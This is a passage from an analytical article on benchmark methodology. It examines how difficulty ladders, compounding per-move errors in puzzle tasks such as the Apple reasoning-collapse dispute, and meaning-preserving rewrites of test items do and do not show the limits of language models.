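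Human measures of difficulty can be useful elsewhere even if they show low correlations inside one benchmark. GSM8K contains only grade-school problems, and over such a narrow range small peculiarities of a problem can matter more than its overall difficulty. METR's tasks range from seconds to about 30 hours, and over that range Nguyen and Fithian found human time to be a strong predictor of difficulty for AI.

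They reached this result by relaxing an assumption in METR's curve. METR in effect uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty in the formula above, which assumes that every doubling of time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the difficulty of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems and allowed its relation to the logarithm of human time to be curved. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 of their measures, though not always by a clear margin. The flat stretch may be peculiar to METR's tasks, and the straight line may not hold for tasks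 longer than 30 hours.

### Effort of a conventional solver

For logic puzzles, a benchmark builder can measure difficulty by running a conventional solver and counting how much searching it does. The count is exact and repeatable, and it requires no human labour. The usual test case is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values to true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list. On random formulas, the ratio of conditions to variables and the solver's effort change together near a critical ratio. If models fail there, the cause could be the amount of search or the ratio itself, which a model can calculate from the text of the formula.

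Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, separated the two with matched formulas. Each formula is unsatisfiable and built on a network of points. In one family the network is an expander, in which every part is well connected to the rest, and the length of any proof by the standard logical method grows exponentially with the size of the formula. In the other family the network is shaped like a ladder, and short proofs exist. The two families have nearly the same ratio of conditions to variables (about 2.67) and the same maximum condition length. Verma measured effort by counting the dead ends that the solver Glucose reached. At about 60 variables, it reached 51 times as many on expander formulas as on ladder formulas, and the same large formulas were harder for five other solvers.

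The language models did worse on the ladder formulas than solver effort would predict, which suggests that solver effort doesn't measure difficulty for them. Verma tested each of three models on 60 formulas from every family in the table and counted missing answers as wrong.

| Share of correct verdicts | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder, unsatisfiable | 38% | 22% | 47% |
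| Expander, unsatisfiable | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Random, unsatisfiable, easiest of the three for the solver | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random, satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Ladder formulas were about 30 points harder for Llama 4 but easier for the other two models. Pooled over the three models, the difference was 1.7 points, well within chance. Across all unsatisfiable formulas, correct answers were slightly more common on formulas that required more solver work (a correlation of 0.15), the opposite of the prediction.

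Verma also renamed the variables and shuffled the conditions in five formulas of another type. These changes affect neither the answer nor the length of the shortest proof. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7%, while Llama 4's rose from 0% to 6.7%. The sample is small, but the way a formula was written clearly affected Llama 3.3's accuracy more than anything a proof-based measure could capture.

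The experiment is a weaker test of solver effort than the factor of 51 suggests. The models received formulas of only 12 to 30 variables, where the solver's typical effort mostly differed by a factor of about 3.5, and they had to give only a yes-or-no verdict. Since every ladder and expander formula is unsatisfiable, accuracy on them is the rate at which a model answers "unsatisfiable". Llama 4 seems to have leaned heavily towards answering "satisfiable", since it scored 100% on the satisfiable formulas and 0% on the random unsatisfiable ones. The results don't rule out that solver effort predicts difficulty for stronger models on larger formulas, especially if the models have to show a proof, but they mean that a builder has to demonstrate the connection before using solver effort to set difficulty levels.

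### Items that no attempt solves

Developers often call an item hard for a model if several attempts all fail. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined this practice with four open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each model, they sampled six answers to each of 1,000 GSM8K items and 1,000 MATH items. All six attempts failed on 5.1 to 8.3% of the GSM8K items and 28.7 to 43.5% of the MATH items.

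They then used the same amount of computation for six runs without randomness, in which the model always chose the most probable next token. One run was otherwise ordinary. In the other five, the researchers replaced one of the model's internal states at the end of the prompt with, for example, zeros or random numbers. Together, the six runs solved 10.3 to 22.9% of the items that none of the random attempts had solved. The ordinary run alone solved at most 5.9%.

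Those percentages do not show that the unmodified model could solve the items, because five of the six runs came from an edited model, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Extra attempts may also explain part of the effect. The six new runs solved 30 of the 291 MATH items that Llama 3.1 8B had left unsolved, while two more ordinary random attempts solved 21. Crediting the editing would require a comparison with six fresh random attempts, which Zhou and colleagues do not report.

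The label "unsolved" is unstable under either explanation. An item that a model solves 20% of the time has a 26% chance of remaining unsolved after six attempts, so a "hardest" level defined this way will contain items of quite different difficulty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that any working definition of difficulty is a choice rather than a measurement.

Faulty items also end up at the top of such a scale. Zhou and colleagues found that many of the recovered items can be read in two ways. One of their examples, from GSM8K, asks for the difference between two hourly wages. All the wages stated in the question are between $10 and $12, yet the recorded answer is $20. A run that produces this answer has matched a faulty answer key, and the six attempts marked wrong may have given more sensible answers.

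### Defining difficulty by failure

Suppose a developer runs a model once on 1,000 items, labels the ones it gets wrong "hard", and reports that the model fails on hard items. By definition, this would be true of any model that makes mistakes. Even if all the items were equally difficult and the model had a 50% chance of answering each correctly, the developer would label about 500 of them hard, and accuracy would be 0% on those and 100% on the rest. On a second run, accuracy would be about 50% on both groups.

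Repeated attempts reduce the role of chance but not the circularity, because the difficulty level is still based only on the failures. Setting the levels with some models and testing others removes the strict circularity. A fall in accuracy then shows that the new model has trouble with the same items as the old ones. Kordi and colleagues' check with Qwen3 supports a conclusion of this kind. It does not explain why the items are difficult, which could be because they need longer reasoning, cover rare subjects or have wrong answer keys.

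To support the claim that models fail as problems require more steps, a benchmark needs levels defined by the number of steps. Fitted difficulties are still useful for checking whether those levels are really ordered by difficulty for models. They also suit comparisons between two new models on the same levels, since the aim there is to find which model does better, not to show that hard items are hard.

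### Checks before a ladder is used

Nguyen and Fithian ask five questions of any outside scale: whether the tasks are representative, whether one ability and one difficulty describe the results well, whether the measure has a consistent meaning, whether it predicts success, and whether equal steps on it are comparable. The checks below combine these questions with the problems described above.

1. State whose difficulty the scale measures, and fix the levels before running the model under test. If the levels come from model failures, use other models to set them, and name those models.
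2. Measure the measure. Have a second expert label a sample, or time several people on each task, and report how far the levels would move under a different rule for failed attempts.
3. Look for features that change along with the level, such as the length of the question, the length of the answer or the topic. Where possible, build pairs of items that match on these features and differ in the intended one, as Verma did.
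4. Test several models that played no part in setting the levels. If their accuracy doesn't fall from one level to the next, the ladder does not order difficulty for models.
5. Plot fitted difficulty against the scale before comparing distances on it. A flat stretch means that a model can climb several levels with little gain in ability.
6. Read the items that strong models fail, and remove those with wrong keys or two defensible answers. Do the same for a sample of the items they solve, so that the cleaning doesn't favour one end of the ladder.
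7. Put enough items on each level. With 50 items and an accuracy near 50%, chance alone can move the score by about 14 points in either direction, and with 200 items by about 7.
8. Decide in advance how to count cheating, missing answers and answers cut off by a length limit, and show the results under the main alternatives.

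## What falling accuracy on harder problems shows

If each level of a benchmark is harder than the last, accuracy should fall from level to level, but researchers often draw further conclusions from how it falls. A model that uses the right method at every level but makes occasional mistakes can do well on several levels and then fail almost completely. Researchers who see this pattern may infer that the model relied on memorised solutions or rules of thumb that stop working on harder problems.

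### How small errors compound

Suppose a model makes each move of a puzzle correctly with probability p, regardless of what happened on the other moves, and cannot repair a mistake. Its chance of completing a solution of L moves is

P(success) = p^L

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2^n − 1 moves for n discs. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves seven discs (127 moves) 88% of the time, ten discs (1,023 moves) 36% of the time and twelve discs (4,095 moves) only 2% of the time, even though it uses the same method throughout.

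Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi slightly more than doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A 90% chance falls to about 81% with one more disc, then to 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% as further discs are added. Accuracy therefore appears to hold steady and then collapse when plotted against the number of discs, but it declines smoothly when plotted against the number of moves.

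Solutions to other puzzles lengthen more slowly. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces swap sides along a row, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks, and *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) derives a solution length proportional to the number of blocks. The table shows the chance of success if each move is 99% reliable, assuming one move per block in Blocks World.

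| Size n | Tower of Hanoi | Checkers Jumping | Blocks World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 73% | 70% | 95% |
| 7 | 28% | 53% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 30% | 90% |

A tester can compare a real curve with this baseline by taking the L-th root of the accuracy at each level, which gives the reliability per move that would produce that accuracy. Accuracies of 88% on seven discs and 77% on eight both imply a reliability of 99.9%, so compounding is enough to explain the fall. If accuracy on eight discs were 20%, the implied reliability would be 99.4%, which means about six times as many mistakes per move, and compounding alone would not explain the fall.

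The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every move. A model that corrects its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. Mistakes may also cluster in certain attempts. If half of a model's attempts follow a correct plan without error and the other half start from a wrong plan, accuracy is 50% at every length. A model may also become less reliable as its answer gets longer, or have trouble with a kind of move that only larger puzzles contain. The formula is therefore a first comparison, and a departure from its prediction is a reason to look at individual moves.

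### Apple's puzzle experiment

The best-known dispute about falling accuracy began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested large reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. It used puzzles because the results on competition mathematics were ambiguous. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human competitors did better on the 2025 exam. The newer problems might have needed more reasoning, or the older ones might have been in the training data.

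They used the three puzzles above and River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. A simulator checked every move. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. They collected 25 answers per model at each level and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

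Shojaee and colleagues report that on the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero, which they call a complete collapse in accuracy.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer working, but they began to write less as they neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed, though most were well below their token limit. The researchers also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. They concluded that current approaches may be meeting fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning.

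### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the experiment's design had caused the failures. It objected, among other things, that long solutions might not fit into an answer. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens can hold a solution for 12 or 13 discs. But most models collapsed before nine discs, and a solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and argued that models stop before the token limit forces them to, citing an answer in which a model cut off its list of moves to keep it short.

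Early stopping can explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move in the middle of one. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that attempts at eight discs typically went wrong around move 40 of 255. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 discs. In a separate Tower of Hanoi study, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), the limit was 30,000 tokens and no answers were cut off, so it was not the main constraint there either.

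Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi in a series of short answers. They gave it the current position, asked for the next few moves, and repeated this until it solved the puzzle or made a mistake. They ran ten attempts at each size from three to ten discs, and the model still struggled at around eight discs. The length of the answers cannot explain this failure, but compounding errors still can, because a mistake in any one answer ruins the whole solution.

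When two copies of the model took turns instead, they had trouble with as few as four discs. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. A success rate alone would not distinguish this failure from an illegal move, although the two have different causes.

Lawsen correctly objected that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and that Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing on those cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable cases from the revised version of their paper and replied that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

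Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. This is probably because a boat for four permits a simple routine in which two pairs row across, one pair rows back, and nobody leaves their partner. Repeating this takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. With a boat for three, the solver has to separate pairs without breaking the rule. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, especially in the Apple experiment, where the boat also grew from two places to three when the number of pairs rose from three to four.

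Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. They succeeded at a very high rate, though in too few trials for a precise figure. The models could therefore write a method for solving a puzzle far larger than any they could solve move by move. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so they may have memorized it. Shojaee and colleagues make this point in defending their ban on tools, since they wanted to test whether a model could carry out the steps itself. The two results can both be right, because writing a method down and following it for hundreds of moves are separate abilities. Researchers who base a claim on increasingly difficult puzzles have to specify which ability they mean.

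A smaller objection is that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the simulator accepted any valid one. The shortest solution is much harder to find, so models may have failed while attempting more than the grading required.

### Testing the collapse against the baseline

One of the revised paper's figures can be roughly compared with the compounding baseline. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight discs, which implies a reliability of 99.3% per move. At that rate, the baseline predicts 43% at seven discs and 3% at nine, and R1 collapsed at nine. The match is loose because the 18.2% comes from at most 25 answers, but compounding errors could explain this part of the curve without a sudden change of method.

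Shojaee and colleagues argue against one version of this explanation. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a longer answer is more likely to include a bad random choice. But when they removed the randomness, R1's accuracy collapsed slightly earlier, at eight discs. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but errors could still compound, because a model that always picks its most probable token can pick a wrong one, and a longer solution has more places where that can happen.

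The position of the first mistake is stronger evidence. If the error rate per move were constant, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves whatever the size of the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten discs, but fewer than 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve discs begins with the complete solution for ten, so the model was failing on moves it made correctly in the smaller puzzle. The samples are small, but if the difference is real, something about the larger puzzle made the model less reliable from the start.

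Small errors that compound over many moves also don't explain the results on River Crossing. To solve an 11-move puzzle less than 5% of the time, a model would have to get each move right less than about 76% of the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had near-perfect accuracy on the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. River Crossing was probably hard for it because it struggled to find permitted moves or, as Shojaee and colleagues suggest, because it had seen few examples during training.

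Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the compounding explanation on eight repetitive tasks, including addition, reversing a list and the Tower of Hanoi. They used about 200,000 prompts and three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The simple p^L formula fitted poorly because mistakes at different points in an answer are correlated. They proposed that small errors build up in the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, and that a wrong token appears once the total crosses a threshold. This gives

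accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of ways in which a wrong token can win, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. For q = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A p^L curve that also passes through 63% at length 100 would give 80% and 40% at the other two lengths. Correlated errors can therefore produce a plateau and a steep fall even when the tester plots accuracy against the number of moves.

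For the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli gave the models an explicit rule for every move and shuffled the disc labels so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves, and their formula fitted the decline. They conclude that the collapse comes from accumulated small errors rather than a failure of reasoning. The fit is good evidence for gradual accumulation, but weaker evidence for their account of attention, because they estimated r and q separately for each model and task, and a version of the formula with different assumptions about how errors build up fitted about as well.

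The exception was ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers, and the formula did not fit the results at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. When they prompted it to use a single procedure, the results followed the formula. This is stronger evidence that the model was changing methods than a steep drop in accuracy would be, because the irregularity disappeared when the researchers fixed the method.

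### Later results with newer models

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) examined how newer models handle individual moves, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both set to low reasoning effort. The researchers put the solution strategy in the prompt and used a separate request for every move, so that earlier text could not interfere. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move for puzzles of up to 12 discs. In Checkers Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but on the larger puzzles the models got a few moves wrong more than half the time. The difficult moves differed from model to model.

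One way to reduce errors is voting, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer wins. Voting works well when the model usually gets each move right, but it makes failure almost certain when the most common answer for a move is wrong. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 20% of the Checkers Jumping puzzles of size 13, 100% of size 14, none of size 15 and 96% of size 16. Puzzles with more pieces were clearly not always harder for GPT-5.2. Testing only sizes 14 and 15 would have suggested a total collapse, while testing only sizes 14 and 16 would have shown almost no change.

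Pushkin and Abbé's method had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and combined predictions made from neighbouring positions. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of size 15. The method uses extra computation, but the result shows that the model's score of zero under another procedure did not reflect the limit of its ability.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the Apple design to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It reported abrupt falls in accuracy, often of more than 50%, and concluded that the models depend on brittle rules of thumb. This conclusion assumes that accuracy would decline gradually if a model used a genuine algorithm and collapse if it matched patterns. But the paper also uses p^L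 to describe success on several of the puzzles, and that formula predicts a steep fall even for a model that follows the right algorithm with a small error rate at each step. A steep fall therefore doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Their definition of a collapse threshold, the difficulty level at which accuracy changes fastest, has a similar problem. Any uneven curve has such a level, even one that falls gently from 90% to 70%. To claim a collapse, a researcher also has to report how far accuracy fell and over how many levels.

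Since the Apple paper, reasoning models have succeeded at much harder problems of another kind. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the reported collapse with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with OpenAI's solution of a famous open problem in May 2026. These successes are strong evidence that the collapse doesn't reflect a general limit on reasoning. They don't show that the puzzle results were wrong, because a proof can require deep ideas without requiring a thousand exact moves in a row.

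### Training on one level and testing on another

Apple's experiment could not show that reasoning models fail outside their training distribution, because nobody outside the developers knew which puzzle sizes were in the training data. Solutions for eight discs may well have been included. Some critics still interpreted the result this way. For example, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, cited it as evidence that even the latest models of the time could not reason reliably beyond that distribution.

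Kordi and colleagues controlled at least the last stage of training by fine-tuning models on one difficulty level at a time. They used their ten fitted levels for each of six benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro, ARC (school science), BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning). They tested each fine-tuned model on the other nine levels and compared its scores with those of the same model before fine-tuning. They did this for seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

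Training helped less as the gap between training and test difficulty levels widened, and at large gaps accuracy sometimes fell below that of the original model. On MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on easy levels after training on the easiest one, but its performance quickly worsened from about the middle level upwards. Training on the hardest levels of BBH also lowered accuracy on easy questions. The pattern did not hold on every benchmark. Training on ARC changed little at any level, and on GSM8K the Qwen models showed moderate transfer while the Llama models mostly showed none.

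The useful comparison is between models trained on different difficulty levels and tested on the same one, as in the WILDS test on wheat fields. Individual results are still noisy because each GSM8K level has only about 132 items. A model trained on the hardest levels may also have learned from wrong answer keys, which tend to be more common at those levels.

Earlier work was more optimistic. According to Kordi and colleagues, Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy data often did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. This suggested that developers could avoid the cost of labelling hard examples. Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to their own use of finer difficulty levels, and partly to the earlier work's use of human measures of difficulty, since many questions classed as hard by those measures may have been easy for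 a model.

The two studies also emphasise different comparisons. Suppose a model scores 40% on hard questions before fine-tuning, 43% after training on easy data and 44% after training on hard data. Easy data would then be almost as good as hard data, as Hase and colleagues reported, yet the improvement from easy training would be small. Hase and colleagues also noted that the benefit may decline when the difficulty gap is large. Their result therefore supports using somewhat easier training data more than it supports expecting a model trained on the easiest problems to solve the hardest.

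### When a harder level is a distribution shift

A harder level is a distribution shift relative to a stage of training if that stage included no problems from it. Checking this requires knowing which levels the model was trained on, which Kordi and colleagues knew for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. A fall in accuracy can be interpreted as a failure to generalise only if both levels also require the same skill. Tower of Hanoi puzzles with six and eight discs do, because the same rule solves both. Grade-school arithmetic and competition geometry do not, because a model could apply everything it learned from the first and still lack the knowledge for the second.

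Even with both conditions met, some of the fall may come from the greater length or difficulty of the new items. A tester could fine-tune one copy of a model on puzzles of three to six discs and another on puzzles of three to nine, then give both the same eight-disc puzzles. If both copies score 20%, there is no sign that leaving out the larger puzzles mattered. If the first scores 20% and the second 75%, the scores imply per-move accuracies of 99.4% and 99.9%, and the difference is evidence that the first copy did not fully extend what it had learned. The two training sets should contain the same number of moves, since the second copy might otherwise do better because of extra practice.

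For most commercial models, a tester cannot find out the training levels or train the second copy. A falling curve then measures the limit of the model's ability under the chosen conditions, including the prompt, token allowance and access to tools. Knowing that limit can still be useful, since a company that needs 200 exact steps in a row has good reason to avoid a model that usually fails after 40. But the curve gives no evidence about robustness, because the harder problem is a different task that the model was never shown to be able to solve.

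## Rewriting a problem without changing its meaning

A meaning-preserving rewrite avoids the main weakness of a difficulty ladder because the tester first checks whether the model can solve the original problem. If the model solves the original but fails the rewritten version, the new form is a likely cause. This reasoning holds only if the rewritten version has the same correct answer and is no harder in other respects. Test builders usually check the answer but check the difficulty much less often.

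### Six kinds of rewrite

The examples below all rewrite one base item: "A shop sells pens for $2 each. Mia buys 6 pens and pays with a $20 note. How much change does she get?"

| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Mia hands over a $20 note for 6 pens at $2 apiece. How much does she get back?" |
| Renaming | Mia becomes Omar, and the pens become mugs |
| Typing errors | "A shpo sells pens for $2 eahc." |
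| Changed layout | The same words, with each sentence on its own line and in quotation marks |
| Added irrelevant text | "Her brother is waiting outside." |
| Reversible encoding | Every word spelled backwards: "A pohs slles snep rof 2$ .hcae" |

A paraphrase can give away a step of the solution or leave out something the solver needs. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 1,500 benchmark problems and tested eight open models on the rewritten versions. The most damaging of their 32 rewriting operations split a problem into a series of smaller questions, after which the models failed 48.9% of the problems they had previously answered correctly. In the paper's example, about the total thickness of four books, Phi-4's response was that there was not enough information. The part of the rewrite printed in the paper contains only questions and no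 measurements, so Phi-4's response was correct if the full version also left the measurements out.

Paraphrasing can also make a problem easier. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that paraphrases by GPT-4o barely affected most of the models they tested. They suggest that such paraphrases may standardise the language, or that models may do better on model-written text.

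Renaming must cover every mention of a person or thing, and the new names must not be confusing. One of Thakur and colleagues' variants, which passed their automatic check, calls the second book "the next book" and the third "the following book". It then describes the following book as thinner than the next book, which a reader could easily misunderstand.

Changing how numbers are written may matter more than changing names. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tested both changes on three small models, using 677 GSM8K problems. New names turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 18 to 27% of the problems, and new number formats, such as "5 dollars" for "$5", did so on 40 to 63%. The difference between the two changes is more credible than the rates themselves. Mistral-7B would have had to solve at least 63% of the original problems to reach its rate of 63%, but Thakur and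 colleagues measured only 48% accuracy for a Mistral-7B model on GSM8K.

A typing error can turn one word into another or destroy a word the solution depends on. Romanou and colleagues kept typos out of equations for this reason, but still found questions whose meaning changed when a program split "greater than" or deleted "of". Their word-level edits, which include typos and extra spaces, lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. These averages use the most damaging edit on each of six benchmarks, so a typical edit lowers accuracy by less.

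A new layout keeps every word but may make it harder for the model to find the answer options, or for the scoring software to find the answer. Padding the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or blank lines lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points on the same worst-edit measure, and GPT-5's by only 0.8. In Thakur and colleagues' experiment, extra whitespace alone made 11.7% of correct answers wrong. A tester can include such a trivial edit as a control to show how many answers change after almost any edit.

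Added text has to be irrelevant even on a careful reading, which is harder to guarantee when it concerns the same people and objects as the problem. Adding "Mia has a $5 note in her other pocket" would not change the answer, but "Mia has a $5 voucher" might. Added text also lengthens the prompt, so separating the effect of distraction from that of length requires a control with neutral text of the same length. GSM-Symbolic's irrelevant-clause test is a well-known example.

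Reversible encoding scrambles a problem's text by a fixed rule. The correct answer cannot change because the encoding loses no information, but the model has to decode the problem as well as solve it.

### Checking the variants

Human reviewers can check whether a rewritten problem means the same as the original. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators judged whether the two versions in each of 1,072 pairs meant exactly the same thing, and agreed with an automatic check on 96.9 to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that agreement with human judgments on GSM8K rose from 92.4% to about 97.7% when a second judge model also had to approve each paraphrase.

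Such figures vary with the model that writes the paraphrases. A manual audit in *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) covered 50 paraphrases from each of three models. The meaning was preserved in 96% of those by GPT-OSS 20B, 78% by Qwen3 4B and 62% by Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the three. Auditing a sample also lets a tester estimate how much of a drop in score invalid variants could explain. If 5% of the variants are invalid, they can account for at most 5 percentage points of the drop.

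An entailment test uses a model to judge whether one text follows from another. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) requires the rewritten problem to entail the original. This catches lost information but can miss additions, since "Mia, who has a $5 voucher, buys 6 pens" still entails that Mia buys 6 pens. For a paraphrase, the tester should check entailment in both directions. A rewrite that adds information will always fail the reverse check, so the addition needs a separate relevance check, which Golsefid does with a judge model.

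A judge model can also check whether someone who never saw the original would reach the same answer from the variant alone. Thakur and colleagues use this check, but acknowledge that they did not compare the judge's decisions with those of people. Romanou and colleagues did compare their judge with human reviewers, and their figures suggest that it was too lenient. It found damage in only five of 2,400 edited questions, but agreed with the reviewers on 94% of the questions they both checked. Because the judge rejected so few, most of the disagreements must be questions that only the reviewers rejected, probably about 5% of the total. Invalid questions could then explain a good part of a drop of six to nine points.

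Automated checks are the most repeatable, but they are usually narrow. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) accepts a paraphrase only if it contains exactly the same numbers as the original. This catches a price that changes from $2 to $3 but misses two numbers that swap places. For reversible encodings, a program can decode the rewritten problem and compare it with the original character by character. An exact match proves that no information was lost.

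### How many automatic attacks were invalid

Before Gupta and colleagues, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial GLUE* that many automatic attacks change the correct answer. They built a benchmark, usually called AdvGLUE, by applying 14 attack methods to five language tasks, including sentiment analysis and natural language inference. Many of the methods insert typos, swap in synonyms or change the sentence structure.

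The researchers kept an automatic attack only if it fooled all three of the models they used to generate attacks. They also discarded word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining item, which stayed in the benchmark if at least four of them chose the original label.

*Adversarial GLUE* states in its abstract that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but its detailed figures support a smaller number. Of every 100 word-level attacks on film reviews that fooled one model, about 62 failed to fool the others and 16 changed too many words. The remaining 22 went to annotators, who rejected 12. Across the five tasks, annotators rejected 53 to 71% of the word-level attacks they saw. The 90% figure therefore describes everything the researchers discarded, including attacks that may have been valid but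 fooled only one model.

Some of the rejections would have happened even without an attack. The annotators' majority label matched the official label on 85 to 95% of unedited items, depending on the task, so at least 5 to 15% of them would have failed the same rule. Researchers who use people to validate variants should also have them label some base items and compare the rejection rates.

The filters also let invalid items through. In one published example, the model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The original questions were about learning MMA, a combat sport, at the ages of 26 and 24, so the correct answer was no. The attack changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?", which makes the two equivalent, but the benchmark still lists no as the correct answer. Comparing the numbers would have caught this error.

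### Paraphrased benchmark questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They left the answer options and their order unchanged. They then made 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking one of the six wordings of each question at random, and compared 34 models' scores on these versions with their scores on the original.

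On MMLU, 28 models scored higher on the original wording than on the mixed versions, five scored about the same and one scored lower. Results on the other benchmarks were similar. Average accuracy was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, although the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions. Across the six wordings, models gave more than one answer to an average of 15 to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

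The rankings changed little. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so fewer than one in 20 pairs of models changed places. Rankings are easier to preserve when the models' scores are far apart, and these scores ranged from 24%, about chance level, to 87%. Romanou and colleagues found that a single edit changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases. The two results are compatible because even one swap between two models with close scores counts as a changed order.

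The fall in scores is less certain than the stable rankings, because Lunardi and colleagues left manual checks of the paraphrases to future work. They saw more distinct answers as they added wordings, and took this as a sign that the paraphrases were valid. But adding wordings can never reduce the number of distinct answers, and faulty paraphrases would also increase it. The paraphrasing instructions may have caused particular trouble on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the best ending for an unfinished description. The researchers told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally, so it could have added its own ending.

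An average also hides answers that improve. Thakur and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on a set of hard mathematics problems. For 37.6% of the problems, at least one rewording turned a wrong answer into a right one, and for 9.0%, at least one did the reverse. They conclude that weak models gain more from rewording and strong models lose more. Much of this pattern follows from the models' original scores, since Mistral-7B had solved only 9.0% of the original problems and could not lose any more. Testers should therefore report gains as a share of the problems the model first got wrong, and losses as a share of those it first got right.

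### Grading the severity of a rewrite

A paraphrase can change one word or nearly all of them, so Golsefid measured accuracy at five levels of severity. He applied seven families of changes to 100 GSM8K problems. Six keep the correct answer: paraphrase, typing noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, and the model is supposed to point this out. Automatic checks accepted 4,473 of 5,673 candidate tests, of which 389 belong to the seventh family.

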